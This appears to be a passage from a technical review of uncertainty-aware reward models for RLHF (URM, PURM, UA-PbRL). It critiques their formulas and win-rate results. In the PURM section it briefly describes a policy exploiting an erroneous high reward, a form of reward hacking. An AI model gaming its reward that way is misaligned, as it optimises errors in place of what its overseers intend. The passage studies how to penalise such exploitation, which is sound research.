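In reinforcement learning with PPO, a language model trained on URM's rewards without a penalty beat its starting version 60.2% of the time, as judged by GPT-4. Penalising responses whose uncertainty exceeded a threshold raised this win rate at all three thresholds tested, and the loosest worked best. In a separate test using repeated rounds of direct preference optimisation, the researchers discarded the more uncertain half of the training pairs. Training on all the pairs could leave the language model worse than it started, while training on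 the remaining half produced a better model than using the reward model recommended for that setup. Both results support avoiding unreliable rewards, but they don't show that penalising human disagreement helps.

### PURM: uncertainty as overlap

PURM averages the Bradley-Terry probability over two normal rewards. To measure uncertainty, Sun and colleagues calculate how much a response's distribution overlaps with those of other responses:

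$$\mathrm{BC} = \frac{\sqrt{2\sigma_1\sigma_2}}{s}\; e^{-d^2/(4s^2)},$$

where $d$ is the gap between the two means and $s^2$ is the sum of the two variances. The overlap is 1 for identical distributions and near 0 for distant ones. A response's uncertainty $u$ is its average overlap with recently scored responses, and training uses $\mu - \lambda u$ as the reward.

Scaling every mean and standard deviation by the same factor doesn't change the overlap, so using overlap avoids part of the scale problem. But overlap is a strange measure of disagreement. Suppose all other responses have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A response with the same distribution has an overlap of 1, while a more divisive one with mean 0 and standard deviation 3 has an overlap of only 0.77, so it gets a smaller penalty. A response with mean 10 and standard deviation 1 gets almost no penalty, even if its high reward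 is an error that the language model has learned to exploit.

Uncertainty rose as the researchers reversed more of the training labels, peaked when half were reversed, and then fell. It was also higher on unfamiliar mathematics, legal and foreign-language data. They took this as evidence that the measure captures both kinds of uncertainty. The second finding is ambiguous because they computed overlap between responses within each dataset. A dataset of similar responses would have high overlap even if the model scored each one accurately.

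For the policy test, they trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with PPO on prompts from HH-RLHF. GPT-4o-mini compared its responses with GPT-4o's.

| Reward used in training | Highest win rate | Steps to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 49.1% | 640 |
| Five models, average | 47.0% | 896 |
| Five models, lowest reward | 50.3% | 896 |
| Five models, average minus half the variance | 47.8% | 896 |
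| PURM, $\lambda = 10$ | 54.7% | 960 |

PURM reached the highest win rate and kept improving the longest. Without a penalty, it performed about as well as Bradley-Terry, so the benefit came from the penalty. The penalty's size also mattered, since the language model failed to learn a stable strategy with $\lambda = 50$. Penalising overlap worked better than penalising PURM's standard deviation directly. The three rules that Hahami and colleagues unify differed by about three points, and the normal approximation had no clear advantage.

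### UA-PbRL: few comparisons as a warning

Xu and colleagues designed UA-PbRL to penalise responses and behaviours that people had rarely compared. Its beta prior works like a count of wins and losses, and narrows as the count grows. An iterative update combines this prior with the comparisons to produce targets for the normal rewards. The policy then maximises the average of its worst 10% of outcomes.

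The spread of the learned normal distributions is hard to interpret. The researchers prove that the update reaches the same answer from any starting point, so running it to convergence would give every sampled reward the same target and reduce the spread to zero. They stop after a fixed number of updates and treat the remaining spread as information about uncertainty. In a simple grid world, this spread changed little when they raised the preference for risky routes from 60% to 80%, which fits their claim that it reflects the available data more than the split in votes.

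In the control tasks, the agent chose between a short route through a noisy region and a longer safe one. Routes through the noise varied more, so each had fewer comparisons. In a task with a simulated four-legged robot, time in the noisy region fell from 58 steps per episode with ordinary preference learning to 22 with UA-PbRL. The average reward in the worst tenth of episodes improved from −3,092 to −2,215, while the overall average fell slightly, from −1,815 to −1,896. With the same reward model but no risk aversion, the agent still spent 53 steps in the region, so the spread helped mainly because the policy acted on it.

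Xu and colleagues included a direct comparison with DPL in a test on language models. They trained two models on 10,000 safety comparisons, using the mean-and-variance form of DPL with a risk-averse score. GPT-4o then compared the trained models' responses to 280 prompts with those of the original models.

| Language model | Ordinary RLHF | DPL | UA-PbRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama, 1.1 billion parameters | 53.2% | 60.7% | 61.1% |
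| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 59.3% | 62.9% | 65.7% |

UA-PbRL leads DPL by one prompt for the smaller model and eight for the larger, too few to show that penalising ignorance works better. The researchers suggest that DPL had less to detect because the labels shared one objective, safety.

The data was also selected to contain more safe responses than harmful ones, so a penalty on rare responses falls mostly on harmful text. In a dataset where careful refusals were rare, the same penalty could discourage refusals instead. *Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2024), an earlier workshop abstract on the method, attributed the uncertainty to people's diverse backgrounds. The 2025 paper attributes it to scarce comparisons, although both describe the same combination of an informative prior, a reward distribution and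 a risk-averse policy.
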